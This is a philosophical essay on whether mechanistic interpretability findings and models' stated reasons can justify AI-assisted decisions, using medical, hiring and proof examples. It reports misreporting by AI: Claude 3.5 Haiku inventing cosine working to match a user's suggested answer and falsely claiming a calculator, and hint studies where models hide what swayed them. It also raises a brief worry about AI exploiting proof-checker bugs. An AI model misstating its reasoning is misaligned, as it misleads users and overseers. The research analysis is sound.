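A second network could give the same answer to every prompt without implementing the algorithm. Suppose it calculates *e* the same way but never uses it, and asks about vision whenever *b* + *p* is above 6. It passes the tests in the first two rows but fails the third, because it still asks about appetite after researchers set *e* to 2, whereas the algorithm asks about vision. The network has a feature that is active exactly when pre-eclampsia is likely, but its answer doesn't depend on that feature.

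Real networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also measure how close they come. Researchers run the network on one prompt while giving some of its parts the activity they would have on another, much as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. The score is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The example has four kinds of patient, so there are 16 ways to take *e* from one prompt and put it into another or back into the same one. The second network's answer never depends on *e*, but it still agrees with the algorithm in 10 of the 16 swaps, because most of them don't change the algorithm's answer either. Its score of 62.5% could therefore be mistaken for a partial match.

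The paper's example is a small network that judges two pairs of shapes to be alike if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers built the network by hand to run this algorithm and confirmed that the equation holds for every intervention in the test, including more than half a million double swaps. When a network learns the same task from examples, someone reading its weights learns nothing from them. But researchers have found a way to rotate the network's activity into new coordinates, each mixing many neurons, so that it matches the algorithm.

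The more freedom researchers have in choosing a translation, the weaker the evidence a match provides. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that even a rock carries out every computation if we may translate its states however we like. A match is better evidence if the translation is simple and also works for swaps that the researchers did not use to find it.

Such a match isn't one of the strict laws that Davidson ruled out, because it holds for one network and a chosen range of interventions, often only approximately. Nobody could use it to find a suspicion of pre-eclampsia in a different network or in a doctor's brain.

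### Inferring and conforming to an inference

The first network passes the test perfectly, but so does a safe that opens only when someone turns two keys. The safe opening depends on the keys just as the suspicion depends on the two findings, yet nobody thinks the safe infers anything. A network could also realise the pattern "her surname begins with M and her appointment is on a Tuesday, so suspect pre-eclampsia". The equation would hold equally well for this absurd inference, because it describes only what depends on what, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to one thing supporting another.

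In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) accept a "deflationary" sense of reasoning, in which a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when given certain premises. By that standard the first network infers, and the safe seems to as well. They draw on the philosopher Paul Boghossian, whose own account is more demanding. He thinks someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. A match with the algorithm doesn't show that the network does this.

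But taking the premises to support the conclusion can't always be a further thought from which she has to reason, or nobody could start reasoning, as Sellars's example of Jones and Smith showed. A doctor shows that she takes a reading to support a diagnosis largely by what would make her change her mind. If she hears that the reading belongs to the woman in the next bed, she gives up the diagnosis, whereas the safe opens just as readily with a stolen key.

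Researchers can test a network for this as well by adding a variable to the algorithm for "the reading is in the wrong record", making suspicion depend on its being false, and checking whether the network implements this richer pattern. They can then add variables for a badly fitting cuff, signs of gallbladder trouble and anything else that bears on the diagnosis. A network that matched only the simple pattern might just be conforming to one good inference. If it matched a large, connected body of inferences, it would be hard to describe what it did without saying that it drew them.

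Dennett would think that by then there was nothing left to find out. Davidson would ask whether the rest of the system's behaviour also made sense for someone with these beliefs. McDowell would say that a thinker can ask whether the supposed support is any good, and that responding correctly to a long list of objections is not the same as being able to ask this. A match is therefore evidence that a system infers, but inferring can't consist in the match, because the safe has the match too and doesn't infer.

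### Explaining decisions by beliefs and desires

Zerilli uses Dennett's theory to argue that people can often judge whether a machine's decision was justified without knowing how the machine works. He holds that an explanation can support such a judgment only if it has roughly the form of an explanation by beliefs and desires and lets people predict what the system will do.

Zerilli begins with the explanations people expect from each other. When a council bans tall buildings, people ask for the two or three considerations that weighed with most of its members, such as protecting the area's recreational facilities, not for scans of the members' brains. Human brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, so Zerilli thinks a machine that takes over a person's job should normally face the same demand, not a stricter one.

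His clearest case is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Its makers had deliberately trained it on pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them, to test whether people would notice the flaw with the help of LIME. This technique explains a decision by fitting a much simpler model to the way a network treats similar inputs. In Zerilli's terms, the classifier believed that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that this is a bad reason without further details about the network.

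An explanation of this kind lets someone who already knows the subject judge whether a decision was justified. Zerilli doesn't claim that it makes the decision justified, and sometimes it isn't enough even to judge by. One medical program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat these patients more aggressively. A reviewer who knew only the belief attributed to the program could not tell whether to act on it.

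Prediction is a weaker test than Zerilli needs. He considers a program that assigns prisoners a risk of reoffending from their age and criminal record, but not their race. Since race is correlated with both, an explanation that cited race might predict the scores well. He admits that it would be somewhat misleading but still thinks it valuable. However, a prisoner who wants to challenge his score needs to know which factors the program used, and predicting the scores from outside doesn't show this. This is Davidson's point about the doctor and her checklist. The test that Geiger and colleagues propose is stricter because it also compares what happens when researchers change parts inside the system.

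Zerilli, who had classifiers in mind, also assumes that machines have no ulterior motives and are too simple to deceive anyone. That assumption is no longer safe for large language models, and interpretability researchers now look for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum and colleagues examine the responsibility of people who act on a machine's advice. In their main example, a personnel manager, Herbert, shortlists applicants for a senior post with the help of a program's recommendation. He puts April, a Black woman, among his top three because of her experience, her grades and a useful foreign language. The program leaves her out. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon move on to better jobs.

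Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which of these is true, and whatever he does will be arbitrary. He may wrong April by following the program or harm his company by not following it. Baum and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for an action only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, so Herbert is not fully responsible for either choice. They grant that a track record would sometimes help him. But his own may be as good as the program's, and it is hard to establish how often either has found the best applicant, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

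They think Herbert needs the program's motivating reasons, meaning the information that led to its output, whether or not the program is aware of anything. He can then work out whether he and the program disagree about a fact, such as whether April has more experience than the others, or accept the same facts but disagree about what these count for.

Suppose April got into Yale only because her mother bribed the university. The program treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also as a reason against hiring her. Herbert, who is unscrupulous, agrees that it cancels the value of the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. Learning that the program would have recommended April without the bribe would not help him much, because that would be true whether the bribe only cancelled the value of the degree or counted against her directly,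 and Herbert accepts only the first of these.

The kind of match Geiger and colleagues describe could distinguish these roles, because the algorithm would have a separate arrow for each. Baum and colleagues suggest the simpler method of fitting a model with recognisable reasons to the program's behaviour, as LIME does. They say that even if the program contains no reasoning process, people can still interpret its behaviour from outside. But they also require an explanation to cite the information that actually contributed, and an outside interpretation can fit the behaviour while citing the wrong information. Herbert might then resolve a disagreement with reasons that nobody had, although they could still be good reasons for him to consider.

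### How strongly a neuron speaks for a proposition

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look for reasons inside the network and give each one a number. They collect a set of samples, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with the correct labels, and record how active a neuron is on each. They then use this list of activities to update the probability of each sample, multiplying it by *e* to the power of the neuron's activity on that sample (here *e* is the constant 2.718...) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. How strongly the neuron "speaks for" a proposition depends on how much this changes the odds that the proposition is true:

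strength = ½ × ln(odds afterwards ÷ odds before)

Suppose two of four images show a 3, and a neuron has activity 2 on the 3s and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 start out even and become *e*² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, after the update, so the neuron speaks for "this is a 3" with strength 1. A negative strength means that the neuron speaks against the proposition. In Hornischer and Leitgeb's example, a neuron speaks for a 3 with strength 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. One neuron can speak for several propositions, and Hornischer and Leitgeb treat several neurons as a group by adding their lists together.

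To test whether the numbers reflect what the neurons do, they intervened on a network that classifies over 99% of the digits correctly. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed them far in the opposite direction while the network processed that digit. The network then always gave a different answer, except when the digit was 1. Producing one particular wrong answer was harder. When they reversed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for a digit, the network output that digit in about 60% of cases, except for three digits.

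They also trained a network to have stronger reasons for its correct answers. Its success rates in the harder test rose to between 60% and 80% for all digits. Under heavy noise designed to fool it, the network read 44.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 27.1% for a network with ordinary training.

Researchers searched a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for neurons whose activity supports classifying a film review as positive or negative. By altering ten neurons in the last layer, they changed 97.9% of the model's correct "positive" verdicts to "negative" and 98.6% of its correct "negative" verdicts to "positive".

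These tests show that neurons with high strengths have a large effect on the answer. The results for the film reviews are less impressive than they look, because the model had only two possible answers and the researchers intervened just before the output. The researchers present their work as a broad first trial and want it repeated on bigger models and harder tasks.

It is less clear that the strengths measure *reasons*. If every wolf in the samples stands in snow, a neuron that responds to snow will count as strong evidence for "wolf", so the result depends on which samples the researchers choose. The researchers also choose the starting probabilities, and the network doesn't do the updating. The number therefore measures how good the neuron's activity would be as evidence for an observer who relied on those samples and starting probabilities. Smoke can be strong evidence of fire in the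 same sense, but it isn't anyone's reason for anything until someone notices it.

### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues that tools for explaining AI don't reveal a model's reasons. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits. Theories in the first family explain an action by the agent's causal states or dispositions. But someone with a motivating reason also treats something as counting in favour of what she does, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could ground this normative attitude.

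Theories in the second family are interpretative: a reason explanation shows what seemed good about a decision from the decision-maker's own point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to say accurately why the decision-maker thought this worth doing, and the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that people can recognise. Graff thinks that black-box models and the tools for explaining them don't meet these conditions. He would rather call the tools' results causal explanations, because talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly finds that the explanations people have moral grounds for wanting are often difficult or impossible to get from automated systems.

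Graff is right that there is no answer to the question of what, from the wolf classifier's point of view, was good about calling the picture a wolf. Zerilli concedes that the "desires" of such systems are rather trivial and amount to little more than wanting to do what they do.

The argument against causal theories is weaker, because it is just as puzzling how states of nerve cells can ground a normative attitude, yet people have such attitudes. Davidson would say that a state is a belief or desire only as part of a large pattern of thought and behaviour that makes sense as a whole, and he thought this required language. A classifier that outputs a single label has no such pattern, but a language model is a much better candidate because it can respond to objections, draw consequences and describe its goals.

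A language model can also take part in the exchange that interpretative theories call for. Asked why it suggested vision and not appetite, it may cite recognisable concerns, saying that it wants to rule out the most dangerous condition first, that the patient's blood pressure is high and that a gallbladder disorder would usually be less urgent. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output is not really an explanation, because it doesn't reflect the process that produced that output. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is an example.

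Sarkar's title is too sweeping, however, since a model may misdescribe how it adds and still correctly explain why it chose a question. Researchers can check by treating the stated reasons as the algorithm in Geiger and colleagues' test. If the stated reason is that the most dangerous condition comes first, they can find the activity in the model that seems to represent how dangerous each condition is, swap in the activity from a case where the gallbladder disorder is the greater threat, and see whether the question changes to that disorder. If it does, the stated concern made a difference to the model's choice, as Davidson requires. If it doesn't, the model is like the doctor who could have justified her question but only followed the checklist. Most users can't run such a test, so Graff's warning about over-reliance applies even more to a fluent model than to a classifier.

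*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that people who have given a reason for a decision tend to act in line with it afterwards, so their explanations help others predict them even when the explanations were not quite true at the time. A heat map of the pixels that mattered to a classifier does not change how the classifier behaves later. A language model's stated reasons, however, become part of its input, so they can influence what it does later in the same conversation. Researchers could check for this influence by changing "the most dangerous condition first" to "the most likely condition first" in the model's earlier answer and seeing whether it then recommends a different test for the next patient.

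## What a mechanistic finding can contribute to a justification

A blood pressure reading doesn't justify a diagnosis by itself, and doctors cite readings every day. So even if the entailment claim is true, a person may cite an attribution graph as a premise, as long as she can defend it and say how it bears on the decision. It can bear on the decision in three ways:

- As evidence that a process is reliable. Researchers might find that a tool's answers are nearly always right when a particular circuit produces them.
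- As a defeater. A doctor who had good grounds for trusting a tool may lose them on learning that it copied this answer from a remark in the prompt.
- As evidence of what a conclusion rests on. If a tool prints reasons for its answer, researchers can check whether those reasons made any difference to it.

One finding can do all of these at once, but they are different. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is false, which shows that the displayed reasons were not the real ones, but its sums are still reliable. A defeater also need not suggest that an answer is wrong. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that support the opposite conclusion from those that only remove support. If a technician says that the strip used in a positive urine protein test had expired, he removes the reason to think that the patient's urine contains protein without giving a reason to think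 that it doesn't. Learning that a tool copied its answer has the same effect.

### Having a good reason and believing for it

Suppose a juror has heard that the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe and that he spent the stolen money, but she believes he is guilty only because she dislikes his tattoos. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. They say that the juror has a justification for believing the man guilty, but that her belief is not justified, because it is based on her dislike of his tattoos and not on the evidence.

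Her reason for convicting matters even though the man is guilty. She would have voted to convict him if the fingerprints had been someone else's, and she will vote the same way about the next man with tattoos.

Most philosophers think that basing is at least partly causal, for the reason Davidson gave about actions. Keith Lehrer disagreed in 1971. He imagined a lawyer who believes, from reading tarot cards, that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then goes through the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He can see that the argument is sound, but the crime is so horrible that he could not believe the conclusion without the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent, although only the cards cause his belief.

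If Lehrer is right, causal evidence can't settle what a conclusion is based on. A model that took its answer from a hint but could defend it against every objection would be like the lawyer. Many philosophers reject Lehrer's verdict that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. But even someone who accepts it should hesitate to take the lawyer's word about other clients, because he believed the cards before he had an argument and might have believed them if they had indicated guilt. Even if causal evidence doesn't settle whether the lawyer knows, it clearly bears on whether other people should rely on him.

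### A tool with two pathways

Suppose, with invented figures, that a diagnostic tool reaches its answers in one of two ways. In 80% of cases a clinical pathway is active, leading from the patient's symptoms to a diagnosis, and the tool is right 95% of the time. In the other 20% it follows a hint in the prompt, such as "the night doctor thinks it's her gallbladder", and is right 60% of the time. A doctor who gets an answer without knowing how the tool reached it should expect it to be right with a probability of

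0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

Of every 100 answers, 12 are wrong, and 8 of those come from the 20 cases in which the tool followed a hint.

Now suppose a researcher traces how the tool produced the answer. The doctor can be 95% confident in the answer if it came from the clinical pathway, but only 60% confident if it came from a hint, because the doctor can now compare it with a narrower group of earlier answers. To get those percentages, somebody had to trace many answers and find out later what was wrong with each patient. The doctor therefore still needs the tool's track record, and uses the graph to decide which part of it applies.

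Whether this affects what she should do depends on her alternatives to the tool. If her own judgement is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case, then without graphs she does best by always following the tool. With graphs, she can follow the tool when the clinical pathway was active and use her own judgement when it wasn't, and be right in 92% of cases. If she were right only half the time, she should follow the tool even when it relied on a hint, so the graph would change her confidence but not her decision.

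Graphs can also be wrong. Suppose they name the wrong pathway in one case out of ten, whichever pathway was really active.

| What the doctor has been told | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the pathway | 88% |
| "Clinical pathway", from a graph that is never wrong | 95% |
| "Hint", from a graph that is never wrong | 60% |
| "Clinical pathway", from a graph that is wrong one time in ten | 94% |
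| "Hint", from a graph that is wrong one time in ten | 71% |

The last figure is well above 60% because the clinical pathway is so common. In 100 cases, the researcher will report a hint 26 times, and 8 of those will be false alarms about answers that were probably right. So when the graph is fallible, the doctor can rely more on a reassuring report than on a warning. For the many prompts on which the method yields no insight, she has only the 88% to go on.

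The doctor could also become overconfident if the tool follows a hint that she gave it, because the tool is then right exactly when her hint is. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, and she wrote in the prompt that she suspected the gallbladder, with 60% confidence. The tool agrees. If she treats it as an independent adviser that is right 88% of the time, its agreement should raise her confidence to about 92%. But if it merely copied her, her confidence should stay at 60%, because its answer gives her no new evidence.

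### Written reasons and the real basis

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing this. They asked the model to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as about 0.8. According to the graph, it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

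The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested, and each time the model's working changed to reach the new suggestion. In an easier problem, which depended on the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. When the user offered no answer to the cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers can't rule out that their method missed one.

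Checking the model's multiplication would reveal no error, because 0.8 times 5 is 4, but the 0.8 itself has no support. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graph doesn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

Other researchers have looked for such mismatches on a larger scale, without examining the models' internals. They use reasoning models, which write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended a test that Chen and colleagues ran on two models in 2025. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint made a difference, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned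 such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an opinion to defer to, a visual pattern, or information that it would be unethical to use, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that included one, or about 29%. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that invited sycophancy.

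These percentages depend a good deal on what researchers count as a mention. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. The final answers may also be shorter and leave out most of the chain of thought. In either case, a doctor who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint produced it.

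It is less clear what a model's omission of a hint shows about the basis of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of papers centred on chain-of-thought reasoning explicitly treat it as a way of interpreting models, and recommends checking written reasoning against what happens inside the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its experiments, three small models read that "a Stanford professor" favoured a certain answer, and the researchers examined the cases in which a model switched to that answer.

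The reply is reasonable, because a hint can prompt a conclusion without being its basis. If a colleague asks "Are you sure it isn't her gallbladder?", a doctor may look at the notes again and find a good reason to think that it is. She could honestly give that reason without mentioning the colleague. We can test which role the remark played by asking what she would have done if he had suggested something absurd. If the remark only prompted her to look again, she would have checked the notes and rejected the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on Claude by varying the suggested answer, and on the cosine problem the model's answer followed the user's suggestion.

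In some cases a model's written reasoning doesn't seem to be the basis of its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, in which replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps some models wrote for math questions had very little effect on their answers. The scientists interviewed for the essay accept that these findings, especially those from smaller models, may not hold for the newest models.

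Researchers disagree about how much it matters how a model reaches its answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do, an approach that works best in mathematics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks it depends on what the model is used for, and she sees the appeal of simply verifying the results. But she also thinks that people can trust the models only if the models get "the right answer for the right reason".

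### A proof that stands on its own

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes such a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

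The communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four conditions from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The statement in Lean must really be the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not a similar-looking one, and the proof must be valid. Several independently written checkers confirmed that the proof is valid.

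None of these conditions concerns how Claude found the proof. If researchers traced a crucial step and discovered that Claude had found it through a chance resemblance to a recipe, the Riemann hypothesis would still be proved, because the steps of the proof justify it and anyone can check them. A graph might help someone find another proof, but it would add nothing to the justification for this theorem.

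The proof's origin did matter in one respect. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people had begun to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing a real proof. He calls the worry theoretical, since he has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people had found several that year in the kernel and in other checkers. Breitner therefore wrote a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof, along with the other checkers, and ran them on an inert copy that no malicious code could affect. The proof's origin was a possible defeater, and mathematicians dealt with it by improving the check, without needing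 to look inside Claude.

Nobody is going to read 17 million lines, so nearly everyone who believes the theorem relies on the checkers, and the mechanism that matters to them is the checker's. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports that his own run covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. He is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. Its second draft, at 265 pages, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it took from the Lean version or left unproved. So people may be fully entitled to say that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they can explain why.

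The basis of a diagnosis matters more than the basis of a proof because further information can undermine a diagnosis. The conclusion of a valid proof still follows when someone adds another premise. But a high blood pressure reading and a headache no longer support a diagnosis of pre-eclampsia if the reading turns out to belong to another patient. A doctor can check that each reason a tool gives her is true and relevant. She can't tell from the list what the tool left out, or whether it would have produced an equally persuasive list for a gallbladder problem if the prompt had hinted at one, so she has to rely on the tool to have taken account of the other relevant information.

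This suggests that the basis of a decision can be ignored if the displayed reasons settle the matter and people can check them. The basis matters if people also have to trust whoever produced the reasons, either because the reasons may be selective or because people will rely on the same source again. Most decisions about medical care, loans and jobs require such trust.

### Justifying a decision without knowing its motive

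Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people can ignore the basis of a decision much more often. They argue that an explanation has to supply motivating reasons, which nobody can get from a complex model, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply themselves. They conclude that people can trust a model that nobody understands if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. Doctors trusted paracetamol for decades because of trials and institutions, and researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain.

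They argue in part that the usual tools for explaining models don't do what they're supposed to do. LIME's simple models, for example, hold only near a single decision, just as a straight line matches a curve only near the point where it touches. Explaining why a bank refused Steve a loan takes one simple model, explaining its decision about Stacey takes another, and neither describes what the bank's system did. This is a good objection to LIME, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a graph that researchers have tested by suppressing features in the original model.

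Their main comparison is with a court of appeal. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, not what really moved him, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in an American statute includes wetlands, her wish to protect wetlands doesn't make her arguments any better or worse.

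But Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, and they treat this as an extreme exception. In many appeals, the judge can check the legal reasoning in the written opinion, but she accepts the trial judge's findings of fact, including his view of which witnesses to believe. Evidence of a bribe is relevant because it gives her a reason to stop relying on those findings. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a hint determined a tool's answer has a reason to stop relying on that answer, although neither the bribe nor the hint shows that the decision was wrong.

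Another of their examples supports examining mechanisms, though they use it to show that understanding a system isn't enough for trusting it. They imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates donated organs by fair criteria, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who learned this fact about the mechanism would rightly trust the program less. Someone who looked only at the outcomes might never notice the penalty, because she would have to think of comparing patients by their cars.

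Learning a person's motive can reveal a normative reason, even when the motive is bad. Babic and colleagues describe John, who gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. They conclude that he has a motivating reason for giving blood but, on balance, not a good one, since he could see his doctor without putting anyone at risk. A nurse who saw only what John did would think well of him, but if she learned why he had come, she would learn that he might be infected, which is a strong reason to send him away.

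On one account, automated decisions should be justified by moral reasoning about who needs what and how benefits and harms are distributed. The justification may include a commitment that a patient's race should never enter into the calculation, but whether it did depends on what the decision was based on. The same account includes the example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Looking at who received treatment won't always distinguish these cases, and when it doesn't, somebody has to find out how the system arrived at its ranking.

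Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, give norms and facts more plausible roles. They agree that people affected by a decision usually care less about the computation than about whether the decision was right, and that answering this requires norms and values. In one example, the Austrian employment agency planned to use a system to rate jobseekers' employability. They suggest giving jobseekers the principles behind the system, with arguments for and against the claim that misclassifying people could harm them. But they also want a factual record that shows whether the institution kept to the norms it announced. If an agency tells a jobseeker that it doesn't use race, a mechanistic finding can be part of the evidence about whether it kept its word.

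### What the graph changes, and for whom

Suppose the doctor accepts the tool's answer on Monday, and on Tuesday a researcher shows her that it came from a hint. Normativists and naturalists can agree that she should be less confident by Tuesday, but they may disagree about how confident she should have been on Monday.

On Brandom's account, anyone who knew only that the tool is right 88% of the time would have counted the doctor as entitled to the answer on Monday. The researcher's finding gave her colleagues a reason to withdraw this entitlement. A reliabilist has to ask which process produced the doctor's belief. If the process was consulting the tool, it was 88% reliable, and she was justified until Tuesday. If it was consulting a tool that was following a hint, it was 60% reliable, and she may never have been justified, although she had no way of knowing this before the graph revealed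 the existing defect.

Reliabilists have long struggled to say which description of a process is the right one, and Brandom used this difficulty in his barn example. Interpretability research offers some help, because the two pathways are real divisions in the network that researchers can find by intervening. A naturalist can therefore say that the pathway is the relevant process because it made the difference. A normativist can reply that the pathways can be divided further, by the type of hint or the patient's age, until each group contains a single answer that is either right or wrong, so somebody still has to decide where to stop dividing.

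Sellars required a person to recognise the authority of her own reports, and it seems reasonable to require something similar for reports the doctor takes from a tool. On Monday she knew only that the tool was usually right. From the graph, she also knows one condition under which it tends to go wrong, so she can leave her own suspicions out of the prompt.

McDowell can accept that a graph is evidence about basing, because he thinks reasons can be causes. But on his view a graph is better at ruling out a basis than at establishing one. If the model's 0.8 came from the user's 4, then the model didn't reach it by working out a cosine, whatever it wrote. If the clinical pathway was active, the patient's symptoms affected the answer, but for McDowell it doesn't follow that the tool took them as reasons. So far, the experiments on displayed reasons have mostly ruled bases out, and both sides can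 accept those findings.

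## Whether a language model can itself answer for what it says

A doctor who tells a colleague that her patient probably has pre-eclampsia can expect him to ask why, and to trust her judgment less if she has no answer. According to the answerability claim, only someone in her position can justify a decision, and neither a circuit nor the model containing it is in that position. The claim is easy to accept for circuits, since nobody can question a circuit. But language models reply when people question them, and philosophers disagree about whether a model that replies is answering for what it said.

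### Instruments and the people who read them

Some philosophers who draw on Sellars and Brandom think that AI systems are only very sophisticated tools. Nobody thinks that a thermometer makes claims, even though people say "the thermometer says it's 21.8 degrees". The person who reads it makes the claim and has to defend it. On this view, a diagnosis from an AI system is one more piece of evidence, like the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope, and the doctor has to answer for what she concludes from it.

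The same philosophers add that she is worse off with the AI system, because she can check a thermometer but not how a deep network reached its output. They suggest that if she must rely on the system blindly, she should perhaps not count its output as evidence at all. That goes too far, since a good track record is evidence even when nobody understands the system.

They admit that people often treat such systems as if they made claims. "Amazon recommended it" is an acceptable reply to "How do you know you'll like this book?", much like "my bookseller recommended it". But a customer can ask the bookseller what she liked about the book, and can go back later and tell her she was wrong. Similarly, a dog's owner may lock the door because the dog barks, but he doesn't seriously hold it responsible for a false alarm.

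The philosophers made this argument before chatbots were common. Their examples were systems that recommended products to shoppers, a program that had taught itself to play Go, and a network that matched 21 dermatologists at classifying photographs of skin. None of these systems could discuss its outputs with anyone. A language model can describe what is good about a book and respond when the customer says the plot sounds dull. The contrast with the bookseller therefore supports the argument less than it once did, and the argument's supporters have to rely on the claim that AI systems can't undertake commitments. The philosophers didn't say this would always be true. They thought nobody knew which abilities a system would need in order to undertake commitments, or how to test for them.

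### Conforming to inferences and being bound by them

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models in particular do not answer for what they say. Sambrotta (2026) sets out and defends its argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. When a model writes that a coin is copper and so conducts electricity, its output conforms to a good inference. The paper denies that the model is bound by that inference, though a speaker would be.

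The paper bases this partly on how children and models learn. When a child says something false, her parents treat her as having made a commitment that she should defend or take back. Training a model only makes some sequences of words more likely than others. Developers later use people's ratings to correct the model, but according to the paper this only adjusts its statistics. The model learns which words tend to go together, and the paper holds that this is a different kind of norm from the norms of inference.

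That description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. When developers reward a model only for proofs that pass a computer check, they select for steps that follow logically, regardless of which words people usually write next. The comparison with children is also less clear than it looks. On Sellars's account, parents at first train a child much as an owner trains a dog, and her early words don't yet express knowledge. If this training can turn a child into someone who answers for what she says, we need an argument for why other training couldn't do the same for a model. Sambrotta can reply that parents treat the child as answerable from early on, and that she grows into the role. But people could start treating models that way too, so this reply doesn't show that anything about models prevents them from growing into the role.

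Sambrotta also thinks that no amount of sophisticated behaviour can show that a model has entered the space of reasons. Fenoglio agrees, calling the requirement "not behavioral but positional". Yet parents can judge only by a child's behaviour when they decide that she is old enough to be held to her word. Her behaviour may not give her this standing, but it is surely part of what makes granting it reasonable.

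### What a model's statements might be instead

If a model's statements aren't assertions, we need some other account of them, and Sambrotta considers several. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that he can have a refund. We could say that the airline made the assertion through the chatbot, as it might have done through a letter. This is plausible for the airline, but Sambrotta points out that in ordinary conversations a chatbot often speaks on nobody's behalf. If a student asks a general-purpose model what Hegel meant by recognition, its developer has probably never considered the question.

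Another suggestion is that models make "proto-assertions", like those of a child just learning to talk. Sambrotta rejects this too, because he thinks a child partly grasps the norms of inference, while a model responds to norms of another kind. His reply depends on whether the paper's account of training is correct.

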